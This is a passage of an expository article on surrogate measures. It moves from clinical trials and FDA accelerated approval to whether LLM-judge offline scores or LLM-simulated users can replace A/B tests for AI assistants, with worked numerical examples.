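In the control group, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of people solve their problem, compared with 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% with the new version. In both arms, people who give a thumbs-up are twice as likely to solve their problem as people who don't, and 70% give one with the new version, compared with 50% in the control group. An analyst who knew only the control group's success rates would apply them to the new version's thumbs-up share and predict 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%.

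The predicted effect was a gain of 8 percentage points, but the true effect is a loss of 9. The 17-point difference comes from the change in what a rating means. Perhaps the new version sounds more certain, so people give a thumbs-up before trying advice that doesn't work.

The fall from 80% to 60% doesn't prove that the new version made things worse for people who would have given a thumbs-up anyway. Randomisation makes the two full arms comparable, but the people who gave a thumbs-up may differ between them. The new version may have earned a thumbs-up from more people with harder problems, who were always less likely to solve them. The drop from 60% to 51% avoids this problem because it covers all users, so the launch decision should be based on it.

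Researchers have worked out conditions under which the paradox cannot happen. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a compact set:

- In each arm, people with higher surrogate values have outcomes at least as good.
- For any threshold, at least as many people exceed it on the surrogate with the treatment as without it.
- At each surrogate value, people who got the treatment have outcomes at least as good as people who did not.

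The chatbot meets the requirements about higher values and the number of people exceeding a threshold. It fails the requirement that outcomes be at least as good at each surrogate value, because 60% is less than 80% and 30% is less than 40%. Unlike Prentice's independence, this requirement allows the treatment to help in ways that the surrogate misses, and excludes only harm that the surrogate misses.

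The paradox can also arise without hidden harm. Chen and colleagues show that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the stricter definitions statisticians had proposed by then. A treatment may act entirely through the surrogate but raise it for people who gain little from it and lower it for people who gain a lot. Imagine that 70% of an assistant's users sleep fairly well and 30% have insomnia. A breathing exercise raises the chance of a good night from 80% to 82% for the good sleepers and from 20% to 70% for the insomniacs. At first only the insomniacs do it. A livelier version then leads all the good sleepers to start and all the insomniacs to stop.

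The share of users who do the exercise rises from 30% to 70%, and the exercise helps everyone who does it. But the share who have a good night falls from 77% to about 63%, because the users who stop doing the exercise are the ones who need it.

The conditions that VanderWeele published in 2013, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states them, cover this case by looking within groups. Let w stand for other characteristics of a person that matter, such as having insomnia:

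- E(Y | z, s, w), the average outcome, never falls when the treatment z or the surrogate s goes up, for any w.
- P(S > s | z, w), the chance of exceeding any surrogate value s, never falls with the treatment, for any w.

The exercise violates the condition on P(S > s | z, w) because the new version makes insomniacs less likely to use it. In practice, a company may not know which characteristics matter, or may not have recorded them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) therefore offers conditions that researchers can test on observed data. But testing them still requires data on the outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary to collect.

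All these conditions provide guarantees only about average effects. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* shows that even when they hold, a treatment can improve the surrogate for a particular person while worsening that person's outcome.

### Learning from many trials

One trial usually has too little data to validate a surrogate, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains, so Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues turned to collections of trials. Each trial supplies one pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. The researchers then fit a line through the pairs:

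effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + scatter

If the points lie close to the line, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. This is called *trial-level surrogacy*. It is usually measured by the *trial-level R²*, the share of the variation in outcome effects between trials that the line explains. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the surrogate doesn't help. Each trial estimates both effects with error, so the analysis has to separate that error from real scatter around the line.

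In an invented example, the fitted line has a = 0 and b = 0.4, so each percentage point gained on the surrogate predicts 0.4 points on the outcome. Effects on the surrogate have a standard deviation of 3 points across trials. The line then explains a variance of (0.4 × 3)² = 1.44. If the scatter around it has a standard deviation of 0.82 points, and so a variance of 0.67, then

trial-level R² = 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.67) ≈ 0.68

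For a new treatment, about 95% of true effects on the outcome should lie within 1.96 × 0.82 ≈ 1.6 points of the prediction. A gain of 3 points on the surrogate predicts a benefit of 1.2 points, with a range of −0.4 to 2.8, so harm remains plausible. A gain of 5 points predicts a benefit of 2.0 points, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which this range excludes zero. Here it is 1.6 / 0.4 = 4 points. If the scatter were half as large, R² would be about 0.90 and the threshold would be 2 points. These figures leave out uncertainty about the line. With only a handful of past trials, that uncertainty widens the range and raises the threshold.

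The threshold is often more useful than R² because researchers can compare it with the effects treatments typically have. If new drugs, or new versions of an assistant, typically move the surrogate by 1 point, a surrogate with a threshold of 4 will almost never let researchers predict an effect on the final outcome. The new treatment's effect on the surrogate is also an estimate, so a cautious analyst would want its whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold.

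Schultzberg, who uses trial-level surrogacy to build a rule for shipping on offline scores, proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other. For example, the treatment might work entirely through the surrogate in every trial, but a one-point increase in the surrogate might greatly improve the outcome in one trial and worsen it in another. A new treatment's effect on the surrogate would then not predict its effect on the outcome.

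Disease-free survival after colon-cancer surgery, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, is a well-supported surrogate for overall survival. In 2005, Daniel Sargent and colleagues pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomised trials. They found that treatment effects on disease-free survival after three years closely matched effects on overall survival after five, because most patients whose cancer came back died of it soon afterwards.

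The CD4 count also had a biological rationale, but studies across many treatments had not shown that effects on it moved together with effects on the outcome it would replace, as they have for disease-free survival in colon cancer.

That record can go out of date. Prentice points out that recurrence is a doubtful surrogate for death if the treatments being compared lead to recurrences in different parts of the body. Better treatment for recurrent cancer would also weaken the link between recurrence and death, since more patients would live for years after a recurrence.

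### How surrogates fail

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways for a surrogate to fail in a 1996 article that appeared after the arrhythmia trial. They had medicine in mind, but each has a counterpart in an assistant:

- The surrogate may not lie on the causal path to the outcome. People whose problem is solved often write "thanks", but an assistant that fishes for thanks will not solve more problems.
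- The treatment may affect only one of several paths. A clearer explanation of tenants' rights earns a better rating, while getting a deposit back may depend mostly on whether the user sends the letter.
- The treatment may work along a path that the surrogate does not register, so a good treatment looks useless, as when return visits fall because the assistant finished the job in one.
- The treatment may have effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease. Prentice gives the example of a cancer treatment that shrinks tumours but is so toxic that it threatens patients' lives. The assistant that is good company at 3 a.m. but keeps its users awake is a similar case.

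Even a high trial-level R² offers little protection against side effects that none of the earlier treatments had. If the regression line was fitted only to trials of similar drugs, it may not predict the effect of a drug that works differently. Likewise, a relationship that a company learned from small prompt changes may not hold for a model trained with a new reward signal.

Adding more measurements can help with some of these failures. Prentice suggests extending a surrogate when it leaves out relevant information, for example by recording both whether and where a cancer has returned. Economists similarly combine short-term measures into a surrogate index. But someone has to think of the missing measurement, and in the arrhythmia trial the other non-fatal events the researchers recorded gave no sign of danger.

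### What regulators accept

Regulators accept some surrogates without requiring them to meet Prentice's criteria. A 2024 guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. The surrogate need only be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it.

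The FDA still uses the programme. In September 2026, it gave accelerated approval to a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026). Surrogates also support many regular approvals. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates. Regular approval gives the FDA less leverage to get further trials finished on time or to take the drug off the market.

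The surrogates for cancer drugs are mostly tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the association between these surrogates and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. The studies behind accelerated approvals are often small, and many have no control group.

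Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked how often the benefit appeared later. They looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. They counted a benefit only if patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. About 20 of the uses (43%) had shown a benefit, but the FDA had converted about 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without a demonstrated benefit.

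Another 22% had left the market, and for 15% the trials were still running after a median of 6.3 years. The surrogate was therefore not necessarily wrong in the other 57% of cases, because some trials are unfinished and others did not measure survival or quality of life well enough to tell.

The confirmatory trial often uses a surrogate again. Liu and colleagues also examined the 48 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023 that the FDA converted to regular approval. Overall survival supported 40% of the conversions, and progression-free survival, also a surrogate, supported 44%. Most of the others relied on tumour shrinkage, and in one case the FDA converted the approval even though the confirmatory trial had negative results. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* reports that the practice extends beyond cancer.

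This helps explain why the FDA's own figures look better. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that a 25-year review by agency staff found a confirmed benefit for more than half of accelerated cancer approvals. But Naci and colleagues cite a study which found that drugs had extended patients' lives in only 20% of the cancer uses for which the FDA judged the benefit verified between 1992 and 2017. Confirming one surrogate with another adds some evidence, especially if the second is closer to the outcome, but it doesn't establish that the treatment improves the outcome itself.

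Oversight has become somewhat tighter. Among the approvals Liu and colleagues studied, the time to withdraw a drug without a benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Congress has since made it easier for the FDA to withdraw drugs when companies do not meet their commitments, according to HealthDay (2024).

### The cost of waiting

Demanding proof of the outcome also does harm, because patients die while a trial runs. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients early through accelerated approval and substantially extended their lives. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) warns that Prentice's strict definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measurement could serve as a surrogate.

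Naci and colleagues studied how early access to cancer drugs affected survival in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They followed cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020. About 178,700 patients received drugs between accelerated approval and the later decision or the end of the study. The researchers estimate that early access gave these patients 76,164 additional years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

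Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use in which it extended life, and 17% received one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, and that cost ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The total gain supports early access, but the breakdown suggests that a more selective policy would have kept most of the benefit, if regulators could have known which three drugs to pick.

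How reliable a surrogate needs to be depends on what patients stand to gain and lose. Suppose a drug adds six months of life if it works and costs one month through side effects if it doesn't. With probability *p* that it works, early approval helps on average when

6 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/7

A surrogate that is right only one time in five can be good enough if the drug helps much more when it works than it harms when it fails. If the drug instead adds one month of life when it works and takes away six when it fails, the probability *p* that the surrogate is right must exceed 6/7. Heart patients with mild or no symptoms were closer to this second case than people dying of leukaemia, so their doctors needed much better evidence than a heart recording showing few irregular beats.

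Most updates to an assistant replace a version that already works, so users who wait lose only the difference between the two. A company can also withdraw a bad update within hours. Mistakes and delays therefore do less harm than in medicine, although a mistake can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone notices it. A company could run the equivalent of a confirmatory trial by keeping a random group of users on the old version for some months after launch and measuring solved problems, learning or health in both groups. If it measured only return visits again, the trial would have the same weakness as cancer trials that confirm one surrogate with another.

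## When can an offline score replace an A/B test?

A/B tests of assistants are scarce, so a company would gain a lot if it could launch or drop some changes on offline scores alone. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (October 2026), Spotify researcher Schultzberg works out what a company would need to know to do this safely. Under the proposed rule, a team launches, drops or A/B tests each change.

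The running example is a customer-support agent. Its offline score is the share of sampled replies that an LLM judge marks as correct, and the outcome is the share of tickets that stay resolved. For each change, the team needs to know the probability that it does not help, given the measured gain in the score:

P(true effect on resolution ≤ 0 | measured gain in the score)

The team ships a change if the probability that it doesn't help is at most 10%, and drops it if the probability that it helps is at most 10%. Otherwise, the team runs an A/B test.

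### Four meanings of "valid"

Teams may call an offline score valid on the strength of four quite different claims:

| Level | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | The judge grades a reply correctly | Human graders agree with the judge |
| Across models | Models with higher scores are better | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Within users | A change affects a user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured on the same user |
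| Across interventions | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | Both effects, for many past changes |

Only evidence across interventions gives the probability the team needs, but most validation work stops at the first two levels. At Nubank, for example, Gupta and colleagues had three analysts label support conversations and tuned the judges' prompts to match the majority label. On held-out examples, four of the tuned judges agreed with the analysts 73% to 89% of the time.

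Even perfect agreement between the judge and human graders would not justify a launch. In the earlier sleep example, both might prefer the answer with fifteen recommendations, but the users who gave up halfway would still sleep worse.

Comparisons across models are no substitute for an A/B test either. Ranking a weak model below a strong one is much easier than telling whether a reworded prompt is one point better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an evaluation of 48 judge set-ups in which the quality of the individual verdicts did not always match the quality of the resulting model ranking.

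The claim about users is Prentice's criterion from medicine. A team has no natural way to check it for an offline score, because the score is computed on replies that no customer received, while the outcome is measured on customers. Even if a team could check it, the result would not show whether the score can replace an A/B test, because Schultzberg proved that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other.

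The proof uses two invented worlds. In the first, four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on score | Effect on outcome per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each experiment, the change affects users only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds. But a team that sees a 2-point gain still can't tell whether the change helps users, because half of the changes with that gain help them and half harm them.

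In the second world, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount but through separate causal paths, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. Prentice's criterion fails, however, because users with the same score can have different expected outcomes if they used different versions of the assistant. A launch rule based on the score would work well here, although it would be useless in the first world.

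### How noise hides a relationship

To learn how a change's effect on the offline score relates to its effect on resolution, a team needs a log of past changes for which it measured both. Schultzberg's example has 200 such changes. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on the score and 0.3 points on resolution, and the R² between the true effects is 0.6.

The team sees only estimates of these effects. The offline test has a limited number of prompts, which gives each score effect a standard error of 1 point, and each A/B test measures resolution with a standard error of 0.3 points. The *reliability* of each measurement is the share of its observed variance that comes from real differences between changes:

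reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + noise variance)

This is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the score and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for resolution.

R² is the squared covariance of the two effects divided by the product of their variances. If the offline test and the A/B test use separate data, their errors are unrelated. The noise then leaves the covariance alone, at about 0.465, but makes both variances larger:

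observed R² = 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

The team would think that its score explained a quarter of the variation in resolution effects, when it really explains 60%.

The noise is fairly easy to remove by calculation, because every experiment comes with a standard error. For each metric, the team averages the squared standard errors and subtracts the result from the observed variance. That gives 5 − 1 = 4 for the score and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 for resolution, and 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) is 0.6 again.

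Schultzberg tested this correction on 1,000 simulated logs of 200 changes each, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53. The corrected estimates still had a root-mean-square error of about 0.17, so a team with one log could easily get an estimate of 0.35 or 0.7.

Real outcomes can be much noisier than this. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 A/B tests at the online retailer Zalando, with a median of 2.25 million customers per arm. The outcome, profit during the test and the four weeks after it, had a reliability of only 0.104. With reliability that low, even a score measured without error and with a true R² of 0.6 would have an observed R² of about 0.06.

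The correction also becomes unstable because the confidence interval for that reliability includes zero. Correcting R² would therefore mean dividing by a number that might be zero, the same problem that undermined the "proportion explained" in medicine. A few of the Zalando experiments also had such large effects that, for a typical candidate proxy, the archive provided only as much information as about ten equally informative experiments.

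Provenzano found that removing noise can make a team choose a worse proxy. Zalando measured candidate proxies and profit on the same customers, so a chance difference between the arms affected both. Methods such as the one in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) remove this shared error. Suppose the observed covariances with profit are 2.0 for proxy A and 1.2 for proxy B, and the shared error accounts for 1.0 and 0.4 of them. After correction, A's covariance is still higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.8 for B, but the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2 while the uncertainty from having few experiments has stayed the same. The team would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

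In simulations matched to Zalando's archive, the uncorrected measure ordered pairs of proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the worst corrected measure. This is not evidence against Schultzberg's correction, which assumes there is no shared error to remove. A launch threshold also depends on the actual strength of the relationship, while a ranking needs only the right order.

### Ship, kill or test

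With the corrected numbers, the team can predict a new change's effect on resolution from its measured gain *x* in the score. In the example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and resolution by 0.05 points. If effects follow a normal distribution, then

predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

The slope is the covariance divided by the score's observed variance, 0.465 / 5. The observed variance includes noise, which belongs in the calculation because the new change's score is noisy too, and part of any large gain is probably luck. The true effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465² / 5) ≈ 0.216 points.

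Suppose a new prompt raises the score by 2 points. The predicted effect on resolution is 0.19 points, or 0.88 standard deviations above zero, so the chance that the prompt doesn't help is about 19%, and the team should run an A/B test. If the prompt raises the score by 4 points instead, that chance is about 4%, and the team can ship without one.

The threshold lies where the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves exactly 10% of the normal distribution at or below zero:

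*x* = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 2.94

By the same reasoning, the team kills changes that score below −3.02. It ships about 14% of changes and kills about 6% on the offline score alone, so it settles a fifth of its decisions without an A/B test. The risk that a shipped change fails to help is 10% right at the shipping threshold, but averages about 5% across all the changes shipped this way. Those changes raise resolution by an average of 0.38 points.

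The shipping threshold is the surrogate threshold effect from medicine, with a different tolerance for error. It depends heavily on how well the score predicts the outcome:

| True R² | Ship above | Changes shipped | Changes killed | Changes still tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which few surrogates in medicine approach, the team has to test more than half of its changes, because most changes have small effects whose direction is hard to predict. A stricter risk limit requires more testing. At 5% risk and an R² of 0.3, the threshold is 6.28 points and the team ships one change in 200 without a test.

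Noise in the new score also raises the threshold. At an R² of 0.6 and 10% risk, the threshold is 2.36 points if the score's standard error is 0.5, and 5.18 if it is 2. A team can usually halve the standard error by using four times as many test prompts, but the threshold would still be about 2.2 points with no noise, because offline scores predict A/B results imperfectly.

These thresholds are exact only if the team knows the true averages, variances and covariance. It has to estimate them from its log of past changes, and errors in the estimates can make the threshold too low. Schultzberg simulated this for rules meant to limit the share of shipped changes that don't help to 5%. With 100 past changes, one log in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit, and with 400, 6% of logs did. In the worst case, 16.8% of the shipped changes did not help. A team therefore has to run a few hundred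 comparable A/B tests before it can skip perhaps a fifth of the later ones.

### A judge that treats the two versions differently

A judge whose accuracy differs between two versions can rank them in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of confident-sounding answers, and even a small difference can be enough. A judge's accuracy consists of its *sensitivity*, the share of good replies it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad replies it fails. In Schultzberg's example, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%.

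Suppose 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are, a true gain of 2.0 points. If the judge is equally accurate on both, it passes

- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%

The measured gain is 1.70 points, which is the true gain multiplied by 0.85 (the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). A constant factor doesn't affect the decision if the team learned its threshold with the same judge, because the threshold already reflects it.

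If the judge is three percentage points less sensitive to the new version's replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, it passes 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of them. The gain of 2.0 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

If the true gain is slightly smaller, at 1.6 points, the judge measures a loss 58% of the time with 1,000 prompts per version. With 100,000 prompts per version, it would measure a loss almost every time, because its average result is a loss of about half a point.

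A new model is more likely to cause this than a small prompt edit, because it usually changes the style of the replies, and judges tend to favour text like their own. A bias in one judge is weak evidence of the same bias in another. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for long answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this preference also varies between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's judge may not work for another's. A vote among several judges may not help either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports that judges tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five did no better than the best single judge.

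The remedy is to have people grade a sample of the replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from such a sample and working backwards to the true share of good replies:

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version, this gives (0.583 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65, or 65%, which is correct. But the sample has to include replies from both versions. A team that checked its judge only on the old version would use a sensitivity of 0.90, get 62.7%, and still conclude that the new version was worse.

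To detect a three-point gap in the judge's sensitivity by estimating it with a standard error of 1 point, a team needs about 2,000 good replies from each version, which takes more than 6,000 human verdicts in all. With that many verdicts, the team could compare the versions directly, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, and would not need the judge. If the team knows only that neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than three points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

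### A trial on 183 headlines

Schultzberg ran the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly assigned visitors between 2013 and 2015. The archive holds 32,487 tests. Schultzberg took one part of it, removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, and kept 183 headline changes, each from a separate test.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

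Both measurements were precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could lower R² by only about a third. Corrected for that noise, R² was still just 0.023. At 10% risk, the fitted rule would have shipped a headline only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change went to an A/B test. Schultzberg also analyzed ten kinds of headline change separately. R² was at most 0.15, and none of the relationships was distinguishable from zero. But there were only 9 to 27 changes of each kind, so the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

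The rule correctly told the team to keep testing, since its score was useless. But the result provides little evidence about whether language models can predict clicks, because the judge was grading something else. It rewarded headlines that revealed the main point, and readers may click to learn what a headline leaves out. A company has a similar mismatch if its judge grades correctness while its A/B tests measure return visits, and it can't assume that a precise score will compensate for that mismatch.

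### What can go wrong with the log

The strongest assumption is that past changes and the next one come from the same population, so the old relationship still holds. When Schultzberg simulated a relationship that broke down after the team began using the rule, 31% of the shipped changes failed to help, although the rule was meant to guarantee a limit of 10%. Li (2025) argues in *Learning Across Experiments and Time* that A/B tests at large companies rarely share one distribution of effects. On 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, pulling each noisy estimate towards the overall average reduced the error by 1.2%, while pulling it towards the average of similar experiments reduced the error by 27.2%. Li studied effects on single metrics rather than the link between two, but the result casts doubt on whether prompt edits, retrieval changes and new models all belong in one log.

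Mixing them can create a relationship out of nothing. Imagine that prompt edits on average lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points and new models raise both by 3. Within each group the effects have a variance of 1, and the score says nothing about the outcome. In the combined log, the distance between the two groups adds 9 to the covariance and to both variances:

R² = 9² / ((1 + 9) × (1 + 9)) = 0.81

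The score can distinguish a new model from a prompt edit, but the team already knew which was which. Benchmarks that compare models of very different ability are an extreme case of the same mistake.

In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg combined one class of changes with an R² of 0.72 and another with an R² of 0.02, and the combined log had an R² of 0.27. When a team applied the combined rule, set for a 5% risk, to the weaker class, it shipped about a tenth of the changes, and 10.6% of those did not help. A separate rule for that class would have set the threshold at 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test. Schultzberg advises defining the classes in advance and never combining them. This makes the shortage of data worse, since 200 past changes split evenly into four classes leave only 50 in each.

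Assuming normally distributed effects seems to do little harm when tails are moderately heavy or score effects are skewed, but far more when some changes come from a hidden group. With a stated risk of 10%, moderately heavy tails raised the actual failure rate among shipped changes from 5.2% to 6.0%, and skewed score effects lowered it to 4.2%. When one change in five came from an unrecognised group with a weaker link, 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, even though the estimated R² was almost exactly right.

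Real effects may also have much heavier tails than those in these simulations. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) models effects at Bing with a Student *t* distribution, a bell curve whose outliers become more extreme as its "degrees of freedom" fall. Schultzberg's test used 5 degrees of freedom, and the Bing estimate is 1.31. Below 2, the distribution has no finite variance, so the variance that the correction tries to recover would depend mostly on the few outliers that happened to be in the log. There is also evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. Azevedo and colleagues show that in such data most small gains are luck and most very large ones are real, whereas a normal model discounts both by the same proportion.

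An offline score can also look more predictive than it is when the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures, because a batch of easy tickets will raise both numbers. When the errors in the two numbers had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 looked like 0.98, and 11.6% of shipped changes failed to help.

The log may also be incomplete, because teams seldom run A/B tests on changes that did badly offline. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used their judges' scores to exclude unpromising versions at Nubank. This screening can make the score look perfect, even though one might expect the narrower range of scores to make it look weaker. In an example with a true R² of 0.6, the team tested only changes with above-average scores. This removed so much of the variance in the scores that almost none was left after subtracting the noise, and the formula gives an impossible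 R² of about 2.4. The procedure replaces impossible values with the nearest possible ones, so it reports an R² of 1. A team can correct for the screening only if it knows what the old rule was. It also has to keep running A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would otherwise ship, or it won't notice if the score stops predicting their results.

### Language models in place of users

Some teams simulate the A/B test itself. They tell a language model to act as a particular kind of user, show it one of the two versions, record what it does, and repeat this thousands of times. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, June 2026) sets out when the simulated result holds for real people.

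The simulated users do not have to behave exactly like real ones. Persson and colleagues treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one and translate between them with data from an earlier experiment on people. For a user with characteristics *x* and a simulated response *s*, let

μ(*x*, *s*) = average human outcome among such users in the earlier experiment

The estimated effect is the average of μ over simulated users of the new version minus its average over simulated users of the old one. This estimate is correct under two conditions. *Surrogacy* means that once you know *x* and *s*, also knowing which version people had doesn't help predict their outcome. *Comparability* means that the relationship between simulated and human responses is the same in the new experiment as in the earlier one.

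Language models also give different answers when asked the same question again. This randomness shrinks the estimated effect, just as measurement noise shrinks an observed R², so the researchers recommend averaging several answers for each simulated user.

They tried the method on 417 tests from the Upworthy archive in which only one of the two headlines was a question. They asked GPT-4o-mini, which Schultzberg used as a judge, to predict the click rate.

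| Estimate | Effect of a question headline on the click rate | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 points | 39% |
| Model, corrected with a linear formula | −0.056 points | 48% |
| Model, corrected with boosted trees | −0.072 points | 62% |
| Model, corrected with a random forest | −0.079 points | 68% |

The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly. It probably hadn't memorized the data, since it could not reproduce the rest of any of 300 headlines from their first four words. Persson and colleagues say that the two flexible corrections (boosted trees and the random forest) close the gap, meaning that the remaining difference could be due to chance. But their best estimate still misses about a third of the human effect. That estimate is also an average for one kind of change, so it doesn't establish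 that the model could predict which individual headlines would do better.

A team can partly test the surrogacy condition on old experiments. It fits μ on some of the human data, predicts the average outcome in each arm of the rest, and compares the predictions with what people did. In the Upworthy data, the linear formula failed this test and the flexible ones passed. A pass applies only to the kinds of change in the old data. Suppose a team is about to let its assistant remember users' earlier conversations for the first time. No earlier experiment recorded how people react to being remembered, so the team can't use the old data to check whether the simulated reactions are realistic. Persson and colleagues conclude that a simulated test is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to defend for new ideas, where a simulated test would be most useful.

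Simulated experiments can also lose the main benefit of randomisation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated users with identical descriptions can take on different traits once they see different versions of an assistant. For example, a model that reads a conversation with a blunt assistant may infer that its user is an expert, because experts are more common in that kind of text. The researchers asked about traits that the version could not have changed, and found that these differed between the arms in several families of models. A simulated A/B test then resembles a comparison between people who chose their own version.

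Developers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) bases them on records of real behaviour, whereas an earlier system, SimAB, generated them from screenshots of the versions under test. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulations with the results of 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, giving each simulated user only information from before the test. Launch decisions need this kind of evidence across interventions, but the outcome measured here was the number of pages people visited.

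For new kinds of change, Persson and colleagues recommend a small pilot with real users, and they give a formula for choosing its size:

expected loss = pilot users × cost per pilot user + all users × loss per user × P(wrong decision)

Suppose a wrong launch would cost $0.50 for each of a million users, and relying on the simulation alone has a 20% chance of leading to one. The expected loss is $100,000. If a pilot with 20,000 people at $0.10 each reduces that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to $27,000, including the $2,000 cost of the pilot. A pilot is worth most when a mistake is expensive and the change is unlike anything the company has tested before. If the company cares about long-term results, it also needs evidence that they can be predicted from the short-term response the model imitates.

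## How well have offline scores predicted A/B results for deployed assistants?

Few companies have published offline scores alongside the A/B results that followed. In the published cases, offline scores predicted the A/B result well when two versions differed greatly, and much less reliably when the difference was a prompt edit or some extra training. Search and recommendation teams reported similarly mixed results before chat assistants existed.

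### Earlier evidence from travel and shopping sites

By 2019 the travel site Booking.com had about 150 machine-learning models in use, and it measured their value in randomised tests. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the company's paper about them, reports that making a model more accurate did not necessarily bring in more business. Motohashi (2019) reproduces the chart behind that finding in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of Japanese slides on the same paper. Each point shows how much better a new model was offline than an already successful one, and how much a business metric changed. Motohashi interprets the chart as showing no correlation between the two.

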